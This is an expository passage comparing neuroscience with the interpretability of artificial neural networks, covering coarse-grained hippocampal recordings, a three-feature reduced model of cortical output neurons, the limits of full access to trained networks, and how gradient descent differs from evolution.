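Separated timescales can make the summed activity of a network predictable even where the units differ. In the network [[0.5, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6]], activity combines a slow pattern, which keeps 0.8 of its size at each step, and a fast one, which keeps only 0.3. In the first step, the sum keeps 0.7 of its value if we start from (1, 0) and 0.9 if we start from (0, 1). By the fourth step, these fractions are about 0.79 and 0.80. Once the fast pattern has faded, we can predict later sums almost perfectly from the current one, whatever the starting point.

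Neurons often fail the first condition. An LP cell in a crab can't replace a PD cell, and averaging face cells that follow different axes would destroy the information that identifies a face. The mammalian hippocampus is a more promising place to look for neurons that meet it, because no cell there has a recognisable counterpart in another animal. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018, *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*) recorded 1,485 hippocampal cells as a mouse ran along a virtual track.

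Hippocampal cells connect across distances as large as the recorded area, so Meshulam and colleagues couldn't average over spatial neighbours as physicists do. Instead, they paired the two most strongly correlated cells, then the next two, and so on until every cell had a partner. They added the activities in each pair, rescaled the sums and repeated the procedure, producing clusters of 2, 4, 8 and eventually hundreds of cells.

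If the cells were independent, the probability that all K cells in a cluster are silent would be exp(−aK). In the recordings it followed exp(−aK^0.87). The term aK^0.87 is only about 125 times as large for 256 cells as for one, not 256 times. The distribution of cluster activity approached a simple exponential rather than the bell curve that sums of many weakly related quantities produce, and it changed surprisingly little as the clusters grew. The exponents were the same in three mice, within the margin of error, although different cells were recorded in each.

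Many hippocampal cells are place cells, but the animal's location alone did not explain the pattern. Meshulam and colleagues simulated cells that fired with the recorded probability at each location but independently of one another, and the simulated cells did not reproduce the pattern.

This is good evidence that some statistics of a large population don't depend on which cells it contains. It is weaker evidence for an effective theory of what the population does next. Meshulam and colleagues tracked the distribution of activity in individual clusters, because the recording was too short to follow all the clusters jointly. They did not test whether the clusters' present activity predicts their future activity. The scales also don't separate much in time. The activity of a cluster of K cells stayed correlated with itself for a time proportional to K^0.11, so a cluster of 128 cells would change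 only about 1.5 times more slowly than a cluster of four.

The scaling may also have a simpler source than interactions between cells. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2021), in *Latent Dynamical Variables Produce Signatures of Spatiotemporal Criticality in Large Biological Systems*, reproduced it with simulated cells that did not interact and only followed a few slowly changing shared signals. Meshulam and colleagues claim only that their results encourage the search for simpler theories.

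### One cortical neuron in three features

A simple description can also work without large numbers of similar parts, if researchers keep the conditions narrow. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, using one type of output cell from the part of rat cortex that processes whisker touch. Here the neuron is the higher level, and its branches and ion channels are the lower one.

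They began with detailed simulations, in which each cell had realistic branches, many types of channel and input from a model of the surrounding network. They then searched for features that predict whether a cell will spike when someone moves a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. Three features were enough for the prediction: how many excitatory and inhibitory synapses had just been active, how far these synapses were from the cell body, and how recently the cell itself had spiked. The reduced model adds up the active synapses with weights for time and distance, subtracts a penalty for a recent spike, and converts the result into a probability of spiking. Synapses more than half a millimetre from the cell body contribute almost nothing.

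For one cell simulated in detail, this model correctly predicted in 96.7% of trials whether the cell would spike within 25 milliseconds of the touch. Its average accuracy over seven simulated cells with different shapes and channel properties was 90.9%. All seven weighted their inputs in much the same way, and differences in input explained most of the differences between their responses. These percentages measure agreement with the detailed simulations, not with living cells. The pattern of responses to different whiskers, averaged over cells, correlated with recordings at 0.77, though.

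In one of the detailed cells, slow calcium spikes, which the reduced model omits, occurred in the branches in 18% of trials. The reduced model still predicted those trials nearly as well as the others (86% against 90%). So lower-level detail can vary from trial to trial while adding little to the prediction.

Bast and colleagues stress that this holds for one condition. Their reduced models can't produce the bursts of spikes that become more common in awake animals. Another group needed seven layers to make one artificial network imitate a single cortical neuron over a wide range of inputs. Sherringtonians also need results like these, because treating a neuron as a node that performs a fixed operation is itself a higher-level description, and it may hold only in the conditions in which someone has checked it.

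### What full access changes

The comparison with artificial networks depends on how much of neuroscience's difficulty came from poor access to the brain. A researcher can read every weight and activation of an artificial network, rerun it on the same input with one thing changed, and undo any ablation. In a brain, experimenters can reach only some of the neurons for a limited time, and a neuron may respond differently on identical trials.

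Better access would probably settle much of the argument about motor cortex. Researchers rarely measure all of its input, so they can't separate the effects of that input from the cortex's own dynamics. In a language model they know exactly what each layer receives, which is why Gurnee and colleagues could hold one part of the activity fixed and see how much the rest still mattered. Limited access is also why the synaptic strengths in the fly's connectome are unknown, and why researchers dispute whether a manifold keeps gaining dimensions as they record more cells. In an artificial network they can record every unit instead of a sample.

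Other failures recur in artificial networks even though researchers have complete access to them. In image classifiers, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its overall importance, and language models compensated for missing layers. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Readouts trained on artificial networks, like those trained on brains, can pick up something that is only correlated with the property of interest (He et al.). More flexible readouts don't solve this, for the same reason that Sutter and colleagues' complex maps showed little. These are all problems of inference, so more recordings of the same kind would not remove them.

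The microprocessor is an intermediate case because Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip but gave up control of its program. Their result is therefore better evidence about the methods they used than about the limits of full access.

Access to a finished network also doesn't explain how it came to be that way. He and colleagues mention induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers have argued that these heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, but that doesn't explain why they form during training. Researchers can retrain the network under different settings, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

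In some respects, artificial networks may even be harder to explain than brains. He and colleagues conjecture that biological detail could make it easier to separate an algorithm from its implementation, since cells can carry out the same step in many ways, whereas artificial units all do roughly the same simple thing. They also conjecture that if synapses learn from local signals, brains may become more modular than networks trained as a whole.

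### Training, evolution and design

Engineers plan a chip's separate levels, but gradient descent and evolution involve no such plan. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates at each step how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Evolution keeps variants that reproduce well, without any advance calculation of which changes would help.

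Training resembles evolution more than engineering in that it keeps what works and builds on what is already there, whether or not the parts are tidy. An engineer who wanted a design that other people could maintain would probably not choose the arrangement that Jarvis and colleagues' network learned, in which some groups of units cancel the errors of other groups.

The resemblance between brains and artificial networks has limits. Evolution shapes the genes that help to build a human brain rather than its individual synapses, and the brain then learns. Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, so it combines the roles of evolution and learning, and researchers still debate whether the brain learns by anything similar. People also choose an artificial network's layers, attention heads and residual stream before training, so some boundaries between components are engineered even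 if the computation inside them is not.

Brains and artificial networks also develop under different pressures. A crab's circuit has to keep working as the water warms, and a brain has limited energy for wiring and spikes. Ordinary training mostly rewards accurate output on the training data. Herbert Simon argued that systems made of nearly independent modules adapt faster, because changing one module has little effect on the others, and other researchers have argued that evolution favours modular brains because they use less energy. If they are right, lesions and localisation may work better on brains than on networks trained without these pressures. Zhonghao He and colleagues describe attempts to add such a constraint, for example by giving a network's units positions in a simulated three-dimensional space.
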